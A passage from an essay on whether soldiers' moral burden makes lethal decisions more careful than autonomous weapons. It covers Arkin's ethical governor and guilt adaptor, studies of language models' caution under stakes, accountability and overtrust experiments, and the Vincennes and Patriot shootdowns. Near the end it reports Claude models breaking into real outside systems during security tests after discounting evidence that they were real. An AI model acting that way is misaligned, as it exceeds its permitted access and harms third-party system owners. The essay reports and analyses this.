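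The formula shows why he might be right. For a soldier alone at a remote post, much of the cost of wrongly holding fire is his own death. Replacing him with a robot might cut that cost from 1 to 0.1, which would raise the threshold for firing from 95% to about 99.5%. But this works only when nothing besides the robot is in danger. At the checkpoint, a bomber would also kill the people behind the barrier, so Cm hardly changes. An army might also tell an expensive robot to defend itself because it doesn't want to lose it.

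### The ethical adaptor

Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, with funding from the US Army Research Office, built prototype software that restrains a weapon. One part, described in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016), is an "ethical governor" that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. It blocks any shot that the laws of war prohibit, that the rules of engagement do not require, or that would do disproportionate harm. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters at a funeral and its control software ordered an attack. The governor blocked the attack because it classified the cemetery as a protected cultural site.

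If the target is too uncertain, the robot can manoeuvre to get a better look instead of firing. Communications of the ACM also describes a "responsibility advisor", a component that shows the operator why the robot won't fire. Two people must then approve an override before the robot can use the weapon.

The governor works before the robot fires, and the second part, which *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) introduced, works afterwards. It stores a number called guilt, which can only go up during a mission unless an operator overrides it. After each attack, the robot compares the damage it can observe with the damage it predicted. Guilt increases if the damage was worse than predicted or if a human criticises the robot's conduct. The weapons are sorted into classes by destructive power, and each class switches off when guilt reaches its limit. The most destructive class has the lowest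 limit. When guilt reaches its maximum, every weapon is off, and the robot can do only unarmed jobs such as reconnaissance.

The size of each increase depends on a weighted sum. Each civilian death adds 1. Civilian deaths beyond what the target's importance allows add 50 for each step by which the robot underestimated them, and excessive damage to buildings adds 25 per step. A death on the robot's own side has infinite weight, so one is enough to switch everything off. The adaptor then multiplies the total by 1, 0.75 or 0.5 for missions of low, medium or high military necessity.

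Arkin and colleagues tested this on a simulated helicopter with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, on a mission of medium importance. The helicopter predicted no harm to civilians and bombed an enemy unit, but two civilians died and a nearby building was badly damaged. Guilt rose by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, out of a maximum of 100, and the adaptor switched off the bombs. The helicopter then attacked its next target with missiles and killed more civilians. Guilt reached 100, and the adaptor switched off the remaining weapons.

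This happened only in simulation, and Arkin and colleagues say they chose the numbers arbitrarily, as placeholders. They had designed, but not yet built, a review after each mission that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions. They also assumed that robots would one day identify targets accurately, and admitted that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations.

The prototype shows that a machine can become more restrained after doing harm, even if it feels nothing. Arkin and colleagues say explicitly that the robot has no internal sense of guilt. But the adaptor is a poor substitute for a soldier's guilt. It responds mostly to harm that wasn't predicted. If the helicopter had correctly predicted the two deaths, and the target had been important enough to permit them, the deaths would have added at most 1.5. On a mission of high importance, the same unexpected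 harm would have added 38.5 instead of 57.75. The infinite weight on friendly deaths, compared with a weight of 1 for a civilian death, also shows what can happen when one side chooses the weights.

Smaller weapons also don't correct the mistake that caused the harm. In the scenario, the helicopter killed civilians again with its missiles. If the checkpoint gun mistakes cameras for weapons, it could still shoot photographers after switching to a smaller calibre. The adaptor responds to careless strikes but not to excessive hesitation, because it never counts harm that results from holding fire. A soldier who dreads both mistakes has a reason to look more carefully, but the adaptor only makes the robot do less.

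Arkin and colleagues had no good model of compassion to build into a robot, but they argue that a robot that strictly obeys the laws of war still shows compassion, because those laws require it. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin hoped to add compassion, empathy and remorse to robots that look after children and elderly people.

### What language models do when the stakes rise

Researchers can describe the stakes to a language model in words, without programming in a formula for how bad each outcome would be, and see whether it becomes more careful. These tests use quizzes and gambles rather than weapons, but they show whether a model acts on stakes it reads about.

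In most of the quiz experiments, the model gains a point for a correct answer, gets nothing for abstaining, and loses λ points for a wrong answer. This is the checkpoint formula with Cm set to 1 and Cw set to λ, so the model should answer only if its chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and about 99% with a penalty of 100.

Early results were mixed. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) varied the scoring of multiple-choice questions, from 8 points for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one to 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one. According to Moon, the leading models refused more often as penalties rose, but not in the way that would have maximised their scores. They did better when the researchers split the task into answering, estimating confidence and working out the expected score.

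In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) gave 11 leading models mathematics, medical and science questions, with penalties from 1 to 100 for wrong answers. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% of answers wrong, however large the penalty. Wang and colleagues also found that models' behaviour hardly changed across penalties from 0.1 to 100, even when the models were told to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer.

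A model that abstains often may still not be responding to the stakes. Moon tested 12 versions of small open models under a rule that told them to abstain if their chance of being right was below some threshold. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Larger models may do better. Moon reports an earlier test by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, although at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would still have scored higher by never answering.

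Training a model to be cautious works better than telling it to be. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, taking away points for wrong answers and giving nothing for "I don't know". With a penalty of 1, the model learned to abstain on about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its errors fell from 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 20, it stopped answering altogether. The penalty used in training fixed each model's level of caution. When the researchers trained a single model to adjust its caution to whatever penalty the prompt stated, it adjusted only weakly. A gun trained this way might be cautious, but it would be about as cautious on an empty road as in a crowded market.

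The results for gambles are different. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a sure sum and a coin toss. The toss paid $5 or $15 in the smallest version and $5 million or $15 million in the largest. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would give up about 5% of the average payoff for certainty in the smallest gamble and about 15% in the largest. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from nothing to about 8%. Two smaller open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, hardly changed.

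Four leading models became more cautious as the amounts grew, but the threshold formula requires a different kind of caution. If both possible errors were a million times worse, the threshold would still be 95%, because it depends only on the ratio of their harms. Most models didn't adjust when the quizzes changed this ratio, yet the leading models reacted when the gambles changed the size of both outcomes. A preference for the sure thing is also of little use at the checkpoint, where firing and holding fire are both gambles with someone's life.

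Mikaelson and colleagues also varied who would receive the winnings, using tokens instead of dollars. Five of nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for themselves or another AI. In place of a gamble worth ten tokens on average, Kimi K3 would accept about 7.8 guaranteed tokens when choosing for a person, but wanted about 9.6 when choosing for itself. This looks a little like consideration for the person, but the models may just have been making a reasonable guess about human tastes, since the researchers had asked them to estimate what the person would want and people tend to dislike risk. Claude Opus 5.5 was so averse to risk that it often refused to choose. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what models do when they act for themselves.

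### Whose caution it is

Even if engineers solve these problems and the gun always weighs both mistakes correctly, a critic can still say that the caution belongs to the engineers. They worried about the man with the camera and wrote down 19, and the gun only calculates with that number.

The philosopher Carissa Véliz gives this objection its fullest form in *Moral zombies* (2021), where she imagines creatures that behave exactly as people do but feel nothing. They give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but take no joy in saving a life and feel no guilt about taking one. She thinks algorithms are partial versions of such creatures. For a machine that feels nothing, she writes, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with a number for each one's weight, and this describes the adaptor accurately.

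Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it is to hurt someone without knowing what pain is like. The pain need not be the same, since a person who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. But she thinks a being that has never felt anything can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons. If someone asks a zombie to stop standing on their foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves, Véliz doubts that the pain is its reason for moving. If she is right, functional responsiveness answers the claim that a machine can't be careful, but not the claim that it doesn't understand what killing is.

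A functionalist replies that anything that behaves like a moral agent is one. If the gun responds to the right considerations, keeps harm to a minimum and changes its behaviour when people criticise it, it has everything that matters. On this view, it doesn't matter that engineers gave the gun its caution, because we call a soldier's caution his own even though he got it from his parents and his sergeant.

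One of Véliz's two answers, like Simpson's complaint about rules, is that programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral reasons. A machine told never to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and no list of exceptions would cover every case. This is a prediction about how well machines will perform, so a good enough machine could prove it wrong. It doesn't apply to a true moral zombie, which by definition always behaves as a person would. It is also weaker against systems that learn from examples. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* proposes supplementing Arkin's rules by training robots to form moral habits, much as children do.

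Véliz's other answer, which she thinks is more important, is close to Ryan's. She argues that calling algorithms moral agents lets the people behind them escape blame. Like Sparrow, she thinks nobody can really punish a machine that feels nothing. Cranefield and Oren (2026) are more hopeful about sanctions. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, they set out what software agents would need to explain their conduct, and suggest that an agent that expects sanctions for failure would put more effort into the tasks it has to answer for. Expecting sanctions would then serve the same function as moral risk, though they offer a research agenda, not a working system. Véliz's worry is a reason to keep blaming the engineers, which we can do whether or not the gun's caution is its own.

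The functionalist's comparison with the soldier has a weakness that doesn't depend on feelings. A soldier can reject what his sergeant taught him. If the army decides that every death counts equally and orders him to shoot anyone with a 10% chance of being a bomber, he may refuse, whereas a gun with the same instruction will fire. Véliz makes this point when she says a killer robot can't become a pacifist. If a machine needed feelings to question its instructions, Simpson's dilemma about sending such robots to war would return.

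Learned habits might give a machine some of this independence without feelings, but Arkin objects to them because operators could not reliably predict what the robot would do, and the robot could not explain its choices. Language models already raise a similar problem, since Mikaelson and colleagues don't know why the leading models become more cautious as the sums grow. The models may have learned the habit from human writing or from safety training. If nobody chose how cautious they would be, it is hard to attribute the caution to the designers or to say who should answer for it when it fails.

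## Whether people who bear the burden decide more carefully

A soldier's caution may belong to him in a way that a machine's doesn't, but this doesn't show that it improves his decisions. If it does, people with more at stake should shoot fewer innocent people without letting more attackers through. Experimenters can't ask anyone to make real decisions about killing, so they study simulated ones. Researchers who study soldiers have to rely mostly on surveys and medical records.

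### Care and caution

Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, use signal detection theory to distinguish good judgement, which is how well people can tell two things apart, from caution, which is how much evidence they want before they act. Their example is intelligence analysts who must say whether a country is secretly building nuclear weapons. Some innocent countries look suspicious and some guilty ones look harmless, so analysts will make errors however firmly their superiors hold them to account. Accountability can only change which errors they make, unless it makes them more skilled or gets them better information.

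Suppose a guard shoots 84 of every 100 attackers and 16 of every 100 harmless people who look suspicious. His commander then warns him that he will stand trial for his next mistake. If he starts to demand more evidence but is no better at reading it, he might shoot only 2 of the harmless people, but also only 50 of the attackers. These figures assume that the evidence about each group follows a bell curve. If the warning instead makes him look harder, he might shoot only 2 harmless people and still shoot 84 attackers. Someone who counted only wrongful shootings couldn't tell the two outcomes apart.

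Engineers can make an automated gun more cautious just by raising its threshold for firing, so bearing the burden gives soldiers an advantage over the gun only if it makes them better at telling attackers from everyone else.

### Having to answer to someone

Psychologists call people accountable when they expect to have to justify a decision to someone else. Experimenters can create this expectation, a mild equivalent of moral risk, by promising an interview afterwards. Lerner and Tetlock reviewed a large body of research on when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (1999). Tetlock later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement, and that only "specialized, carefully crafted forms" make people more self-critical.

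In all of those forms, people know before they decide that they will have to answer for the decision. They respect the person they will answer to but don't know that person's views, and they aren't under pressure to defend something they have already said or done. Because they can't simply say what that person wants to hear, they have to think of every objection in advance, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". In a legal task, people who were accountable in this way remembered more of the evidence and did not give extra weight to whatever they read first. That would help at a checkpoint, where the first thing a soldier notices may be something dark in a man's hand.

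Soldiers seldom face accountability of this kind. A guard usually knows whether his commander worries more about dead civilians or about bombers getting through. If he shot someone last week, he may still be defending that decision when the next man approaches. People who know their audience tend to please it. For example, *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals in a simulated meeting, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise information their constituencies would accept, rather than the most accurate information.

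Research on bias is similarly mixed. According to *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, people who expect to explain their hiring decisions usually decide more accurately and with less bias, but in two studies accountable raters showed more age bias. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes an experiment in which accountability made undergraduates less biased against a Hispanic student accused of assault, though the case was hypothetical. In *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, accountability did not significantly improve people's moral judgements.

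Tetlock and Mellers also say that accountability can do harm by making people defend a failing course of action, pay attention to irrelevant details, accept arguments that only sound good, and avoid risk indiscriminately. Its effect depends largely on whether people have to answer for how they decided or for how things turned out. Investigators judging the outcome would ask whether the man had a bomb, while those judging the process would ask whether the guard shouted a warning, looked at the man's hands and used the time he had.

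An inquiry into the process fits the idea of a careless strike better, because the outcome also depends on luck. But Tetlock and Mellers warn that such inquiries can become rituals in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. For example, a guard might learn to shout the required warning and then shoot just as he would have without it.

### Deciding whether to shoot

Schori-Eyal, Sobol-Sarag and colleagues (2022), in *Shamed If You Do, Shamed If You Do Not*, tested how accountability affects decisions much like the one at the checkpoint. Their first experiment took place during a wave of Palestinian knife attacks that began in 2015. In it, 73 Jewish-Israeli students read eight short descriptions of possible attackers, based on real events, and said whether each person should be shot with intent to kill. Some students expected a researcher to question them about their reasons, and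 the rest believed their answers would stay anonymous.

The researchers estimate that the accountable students chose to shoot about one fewer of the eight people. Accountability made students more cautious only when they had earlier said they would feel little shame if civilians died by mistake. Schori-Eyal and colleagues suggest that people who expect to feel a lot of shame already judge themselves, so being judged by someone else doesn't make them more cautious.

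The students expected to feel at least as much guilt as shame, but their expected guilt did not predict their decisions. This counts against the view that guilt makes soldiers careful. The shame was also mostly about reputation, since Schori-Eyal and colleagues define it as the feeling that a wrong has tarnished the group's moral image. A soldier who holds fire only to protect his army's image is somewhat like Nancy Potter's sexist employer, who behaves well only because he fears the law.

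The second experiment involved 157 Israeli soldiers, most of whom the researchers approached on trains to their bases. Some wrote about recent military debriefings, to bring accountability to mind, while the others wrote about physical exercise. Soldiers who expected little shame again tended to shoot less after writing about debriefings, but the effect was only marginally significant (p = 0.07). Soldiers who expected a lot of shame tended to shoot slightly more, though the difference could easily have been due to chance.

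Remembering a debriefing is a weaker prompt than expecting an interview, which may explain the weaker result. Schori-Eyal and colleagues also point out that soldiers were hearing contradictory messages. The politician Yair Lapid urged them not to hesitate to shoot to kill, while the chief of staff, Gadi Eisenkot, said he didn't want a soldier to empty a magazine into a girl holding scissors. Soldiers might therefore shoot sooner or wait longer, depending on which man they imagined answering to.

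Neither experiment shows that accountability improved anyone's judgement. The main measure counted shooting as a mistake in seven of the eight cases, because only one description contained strong evidence of an attack. Participants who had become reluctant to shoot anyone would therefore have scored as more cautious. The experiments could hardly show whether participants had become better at recognising attackers.

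Fear for one's own safety can make people decide less carefully. In *Shoot or Don't Shoot?* (2012), Arne Nieuwenhuys, Geert Savelsbergh and Raôul Oudejans had 36 police officers respond to suspects on video who either fired a gun or surrendered. Each officer did the test twice, once facing a cannon that could hit them with small plastic bullets. With the cannon on, the officers were more likely to shoot surrendering suspects, and their aim was worse. Anxiety did not seem to change where they looked, so the researchers concluded that anxious officers acted more on the threat they expected than on what they saw.

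Because the same officers took both tests, differences between calm and nervous people can't explain the result. But the officers were afraid of getting hurt, not of shooting an innocent person, so the experiment doesn't show that dread of killing makes people careless. It does support Riesen's and Arkin's view that a soldier's stake in his own survival can lead to other people's deaths. A soldier at a checkpoint may dread both killing the man with the camera and being killed by him, and may shoot because the second fear is stronger.

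### Holding back

Many people feel a physical aversion to hurting others, even when they are only pretending. In *Simulating Murder*, Cushman, Gray and colleagues asked some of their 108 participants to perform five violent acts on an actor or a doll, including firing a disabled gun into the actor's face, drawing a rubber knife across his throat and smacking a lifelike baby doll against a table. Other participants watched someone else do this, or performed harmless actions with similar movements, such as cutting a cardboard loaf. Everyone knew that nobody would be hurt.

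Stress makes blood vessels resist the flow of blood more strongly, so the researchers measured this resistance in the participants. Before each act, it rose by an average of 75 units in people about to perform the violence, compared with 34 in people about to watch it and 29 in people about to do something harmless. If the aversion came only from sympathy with the victim, performing and watching should have produced similar reactions. Cushman and colleagues conclude that people are averse partly to the act itself, whatever its result.

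An aversion of this kind might stop a soldier from killing lightly, but it would not help him tell a bomber from a photographer. It appears even when people know the act is harmless, so it doesn't depend on whether the victim ought to be spared. Cushman and colleagues suggest that acts that don't look or feel violent, such as signing a torture order or pressing a button to release a bomb, may not trigger it. If they are right, the officer who switches on the checkpoint gun may feel less aversion than a soldier with a knife, although she puts many more people in danger.

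People who react more strongly to stress may also be less willing to accept a killing that would save others. In another experiment, Cushman and colleagues measured how people's bodies responded to difficult mental arithmetic, then asked how acceptable it would be to push someone off a sinking lifeboat to save everyone else on board. Those with stronger reactions found it less acceptable (r = −0.31), and the correlation with answers to similar dilemmas was almost the same in the experiment with pretend violence. A correlation of that size accounts for about a tenth of the variation in people's answers. Only 51 participants in the lifeboat study had usable data, and their reactions did not correlate with their answers when they could say only yes or no.

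Refusing to push someone off a lifeboat may be right, so the hesitation isn't necessarily excessive. At the checkpoint, though, a similar reluctance could stop a guard from shooting a man who really has a bomb. Cushman and colleagues cite Dave Grossman's claim that even trained soldiers often miss the enemy on purpose. If true, the claim would show how strongly people resist killing, but it rests largely on S.L.A. Marshall's accounts of the Second World War, and historians have questioned his evidence.

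Fear of blame can also make people hold back to protect themselves. Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer (2019), in *C. Y. A.*, surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, in which managers protect themselves instead of choosing what they think is best for the organisation. About 80% said that at least one in ten of their important decisions was defensive, and on average they put the share at a quarter. Having something at stake gave these managers a reason to make worse decisions for the organisation.

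The survey relied on managers' own estimates and had no comparison group of people safe from blame. Managers also rarely have to decide within seconds. Waiting is not always the defensive choice. If an army punishes guards who let bombers through but not those who shoot photographers, a guard who wants to protect himself will shoot when in doubt.

### Giving way to a robot

Someone who feels the weight of a decision may still let another party make it. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people a simulated drone mission with a robot partner. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which one it had carried and how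 confident they were. They then received the robot's assessment, chose again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers first showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation from a drone strike. They also told participants that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so that refusing to fire would not be a safe choice. The robot introduced itself as fallible and left the final decision to the participant. In fact, it could not analyse the photographs, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

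In the first experiment, 135 students worked either with a life-sized humanoid robot or with a projection of it. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in 58.3% of cases, and their accuracy fell to 53.8%. In the second experiment, 423 online participants changed their answer in 67.3% of cases when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than chance.

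The robot's body and manner made little difference. People deferred to a talking humanoid 67.9% of the time and to a plain machine that displayed its opinion as text 65.1% of the time. How intelligent they thought the robot was and how unsure they were of their own answer mattered more. In the first experiment, people who kept their answer were initially 66% confident on average, compared with 49% for people who changed it.

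The participants did show some reluctance to kill. They were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, which Holbrook and colleagues take as a sign that they took the stakes seriously. That caution would give the man with the camera some protection, but participants still followed worthless advice most of the time.

Every participant saw the same grim pictures, so the experiments can't show whether high stakes made people more careful. The participants were also students and members of the public, doing a memory task unlike real targeting. Soldiers might resist bad advice better, although Holbrook and colleagues suspect that real combat would make people more inclined to trust a machine. The experiments do show that people who believe they are deciding about lives, even pretend ones, do not necessarily rely on their own judgement.

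This weakens the idea that a human beside the checkpoint gun would supply the care it lacks. Hatherley argued that people ought to defer to software that is better than they are, but these participants deferred to software that had no information about the right answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think for a while before they see a machine's recommendation, or showing it only when they ask. Their participants had already chosen an answer before the robot gave its advice, so choosing first is probably not enough. Officers who approve targets in a hurry would have even less chance to notice bad advice.

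### Soldiers in Iraq

Soldiers at war bear the full moral risk and psychological burden, but it is harder to find out how these affect their decisions. In 2006, the US Army's fourth Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT IV) surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 Marines in Iraq. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the Marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. About 10% reported that they had mistreated non-combatants or damaged their property when it wasn't necessary.

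Soldiers who were very angry, who had seen a lot of combat or who screened positive for a mental health problem were nearly twice as likely as others to report such mistreatment. If distress made soldiers more careful, we might expect them to report less of it. Dread before a decision may encourage care, but distress left over from many earlier decisions may reduce it.

The survey can't establish this, because it measured everything at about the same time. Anger may lead to mistreatment, but soldiers may also become angry or distressed because of what they have done. Units in the most dangerous places would see more combat and have more contact with civilians they suspected of helping insurgents. Mistreatment is also broader than careless strikes, and includes things like kicking someone or wrecking a house. And soldiers may not have admitted everything, even on an anonymous survey.

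Arkin has used these findings to argue for robots that restrain themselves. The findings are good evidence that the capacity to feel guilt doesn't reliably protect civilians, but they don't show that a robot would do better, because no robot was sent on the same patrols. They also don't show that guilt is useless, since most of the soldiers reported no mistreatment, and an army of people who felt no guilt might have behaved far worse.

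### Distress after killing

The distress most relevant to the burden argument is moral injury. *Conscientious Centaurs* (Alexander, 2025) quotes two influential definitions. Brett Litz and colleagues define moral injury in terms of doing, failing to prevent, witnessing or learning about acts that violate one's deepest moral beliefs. A soldier who shot the man with the camera could have a moral injury in this sense. Jonathan Shay, a psychiatrist who treated Vietnam veterans, defines it as a betrayal of what is right by someone with legitimate authority when the stakes are high. This definition could cover a soldier whose commander ordered the shot and then covered it up.

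Moral injury overlaps with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), but PTSD involves reactions to danger, such as flashbacks and being easily startled, while moral injury centres on guilt, shame and alienation. A soldier who nearly died in an ambush may have severe PTSD without having done anything he regrets. The number of PTSD cases is therefore a poor measure of how much killing troubles people.

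Killing seems to cause psychological harm beyond the effects of combat in general. Shira Maguen and colleagues (2010) studied 2,797 American soldiers who had returned from Iraq, 40% of whom reported killing someone or being responsible for a death. Even after the researchers accounted for how much combat the soldiers had seen, those who reported killing had more symptoms of PTSD and more problems with alcohol, anger and relationships.

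Maguen and colleagues' findings support the claim that soldiers bear a burden that machines don't. They provide little evidence about whether the burden made the soldiers careful, because the researchers measured distress after the soldiers came home, not what they did before they fired. Later distress could improve a decision only if the soldier expected it and let that expectation guide him, and in Schori-Eyal and colleagues' experiments expected guilt had no measurable effect.

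The burden of one killing could even make the next decision worse. Maguen and colleagues linked killing to anger, and MHAT IV linked anger to mistreatment of civilians. The two studies looked at different soldiers at different times, so they don't prove that killing leads to mistreatment. But they give an army a reason to take soldiers off checkpoint duty after they kill someone, rather than counting on their distress to make them more careful.

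### Drone crews

Drone crews offer a partial test of what happens when soldiers kill without danger to themselves. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of manned aircraft. After adjusting for factors such as age and earlier deployments, they found no significant difference in rates of mental health diagnoses. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed 1,084 drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms consistent with PTSD, compared with 10% to 18% of troops returning from deployment in other studies.

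These results are compatible because the comparison groups differ. Drone pilots seem to suffer about as much as other pilots but less than ground troops. Heller relies on the comparison with ground troops when he argues that many people who kill remotely feel little burden. But ground troops also face ambushes and roadside bombs, so their higher rates of PTSD may reflect danger more than guilt.

Medical records may also miss many cases. The rate in Chappelle and colleagues' survey was several times higher than the rate in drone operators' medical records, which was below 1%. Pilots have a reason not to report symptoms, because a diagnosis can stop them flying. Some of the distress among drone crews may also come from long shifts and boredom rather than killing.

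Other evidence suggests that distance doesn't always bring detachment. Alexander quotes a review by Rajiv Saini and colleagues reporting that studies have consistently found more psychiatric symptoms in drone crews than in crews of manned aircraft. This conflicts with Otto and Webber's finding, perhaps because the studies measured symptoms differently. A former wing commander at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews fly many of the American drone missions, said that the fighting was "18 inches away", the distance to the screen. A crew member who watches a man for days before killing him may know more about him than an infantryman would.

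These studies of drone crews show who is burdened, but none tested whether distressed crews made fewer mistakes than detached ones. To test this, researchers would need to match crews' psychological records with the results of their strikes, and compare crews who faced similar targets with similar information. They would also need to count the attacks that crews wrongly held back from, which rarely leave a record.

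### Guilt for what a machine does

Alexander, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, doubts that autonomous weapons will spare soldiers this burden. Paul Scharre, who writes about military technology, expects that fewer soldiers would suffer moral injury if machines did the killing. Alexander replies that soldiers who work with such machines may become "enmeshed" with them and feel responsible for what the machines do, particularly if it violates the laws of war. He offers this as a theory and has no data on people who have used autonomous weapons.

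Part of his case comes from the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who thought that a person and a tool acting together form a new unit. Latour said that when a chimpanzee uses a stick to knock down a banana, the chimpanzee and the stick reach the fruit together. Alexander compares this to a Marine who regards his rifle as part of himself. He admits that the Marine chooses his target, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its own. But he points out that nobody controls a bullet once it leaves the barrel, and the Marine still feels responsible for where it lands.

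The comparison is weak, because the Marine aimed at someone in particular and the officer who switched on the checkpoint gun didn't. Alexander's comparison with a company commander fits the officer better. A commander can't control every Marine on patrol but may still feel responsible if one of them murders a civilian. Alexander also asks readers to imagine a passenger whose self-driving car kills a pedestrian. The passenger would probably feel terrible, even though the car was driving. Like Williams's lorry driver, the passenger might feel regret without being to blame.

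If Alexander is right, young soldiers may still feel the guilt Riesen hopes to spare them, and Heller has some support for his view that whoever activates a weapon can carry the burden. But this guilt may come too late to make anyone more careful. Alexander cites the psychotherapist Edward Tick, who says that troops who fight from a distance may not come to terms with what they did until long after their service, if at all.

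Expected guilt could still influence where an officer puts the gun, if she takes it seriously. Alexander recommends more ethics training for people who use autonomous weapons, and wants chaplains and mental health specialists to help shape policy on these weapons. He also quotes the philosopher Jai Galliott, who suggests that operators may suffer moral injury because they can't make sure that a weapon kills justly. An officer who feared this would have a reason to insist on a stop switch, and on having someone close enough to use it when a deaf man walks up the road.

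## What deployed targeting systems show

For decades, armies and navies have given the people supervising automated weapons the authority to hold fire. Some of these weapons have killed the wrong people, and investigators have occasionally published enough to show who made the decision, what was at stake for them and what happened to them afterwards. In these cases the machines mostly tracked aircraft or recommended targets, and a person usually gave the order to fire, so the cases are better evidence about people who share a decision with a machine than about machines acting alone.

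### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. Captain Will Rogers gave the order while his crew were in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats and the airliner, which hadn't answered radio warnings, was flying straight towards them. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), he had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. He also had a recent example of excessive hesitation. The year before, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles and killed 37 sailors. The Stark's captain had not fired, and the navy relieved him of command.

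Aegis, the cruiser's radar and combat system, correctly showed the airliner climbing. A sailor monitoring the system kept reporting that the plane was descending towards the ship, and by the end he was shouting. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed this on without checking the console in front of him. Navy medical staff suggested that the sailor's mind had rejected data that didn't fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The investigators concluded that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

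The machine may have been partly at fault, though. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, a history published by the US Navy, explains that Aegis had changed the airliner's track number and reassigned the old one to an American jet descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Aegis also couldn't identify types of aircraft, so even a crew that read every display correctly would have had to judge what was approaching.

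Rogers's stake in the decision seems to have given him reasons both to wait and to fire. He refused his adviser's request to fire at 20 miles, and the investigators took the delay as a sign that he understood how serious firing would be. But they also listed the attack on the Stark among his reasons for firing. David Carlson, who commanded a nearby frigate and was not in the gunfight, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to Cox, Carlson didn't report this because he assumed Aegis gave Rogers a better picture than his own radar did.

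The investigators found no negligence and recommended no discipline. A general sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure, but the Secretary of Defense had it withdrawn. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military decoration, at the end of his tour. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the United States apologised and offered the families compensation. Filler writes that a captain who is asleep when her ship collides with another still loses her command, because responsibility comes with authority. The navy held the Stark's captain to something like that standard, but not Rogers. Other captains could reasonably have concluded that waiting was riskier for their careers than shooting.

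Filler also distinguishes traceability, the ability to reconstruct how a decision was made, from accountability, which requires a person to answer for it. Data tapes from the Vincennes let investigators follow the last minutes almost second by second, but nobody had to answer for what the investigators found.

People may make this kind of mistake because they are afraid, but machines can make a similar one without fear. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), the AI company Anthropic examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. The sailor on the Vincennes,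 who had good reason to fear for his life, also stuck to what he had been told despite the evidence on his screen. The models faced no such danger, so removing it does not necessarily prevent the error.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews operating Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot (FlightGlobal). The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot system had misclassified the aircraft as attacking missiles. It classified one as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar.

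It is harder to say who decided to fire here than on the Vincennes. According to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report, US Central Command stated that the crew who hit the Tornado had fired "in perceived self-defense" and followed procedures, and it blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder. But the Defense Science Board described the operating protocol as "largely automatic" and said the army had trained crews to trust the software. The crew that fired thought they were defending themselves, so they had a lot at stake, but this could hardly make them more discerning if the software's classification was most of the information they had.

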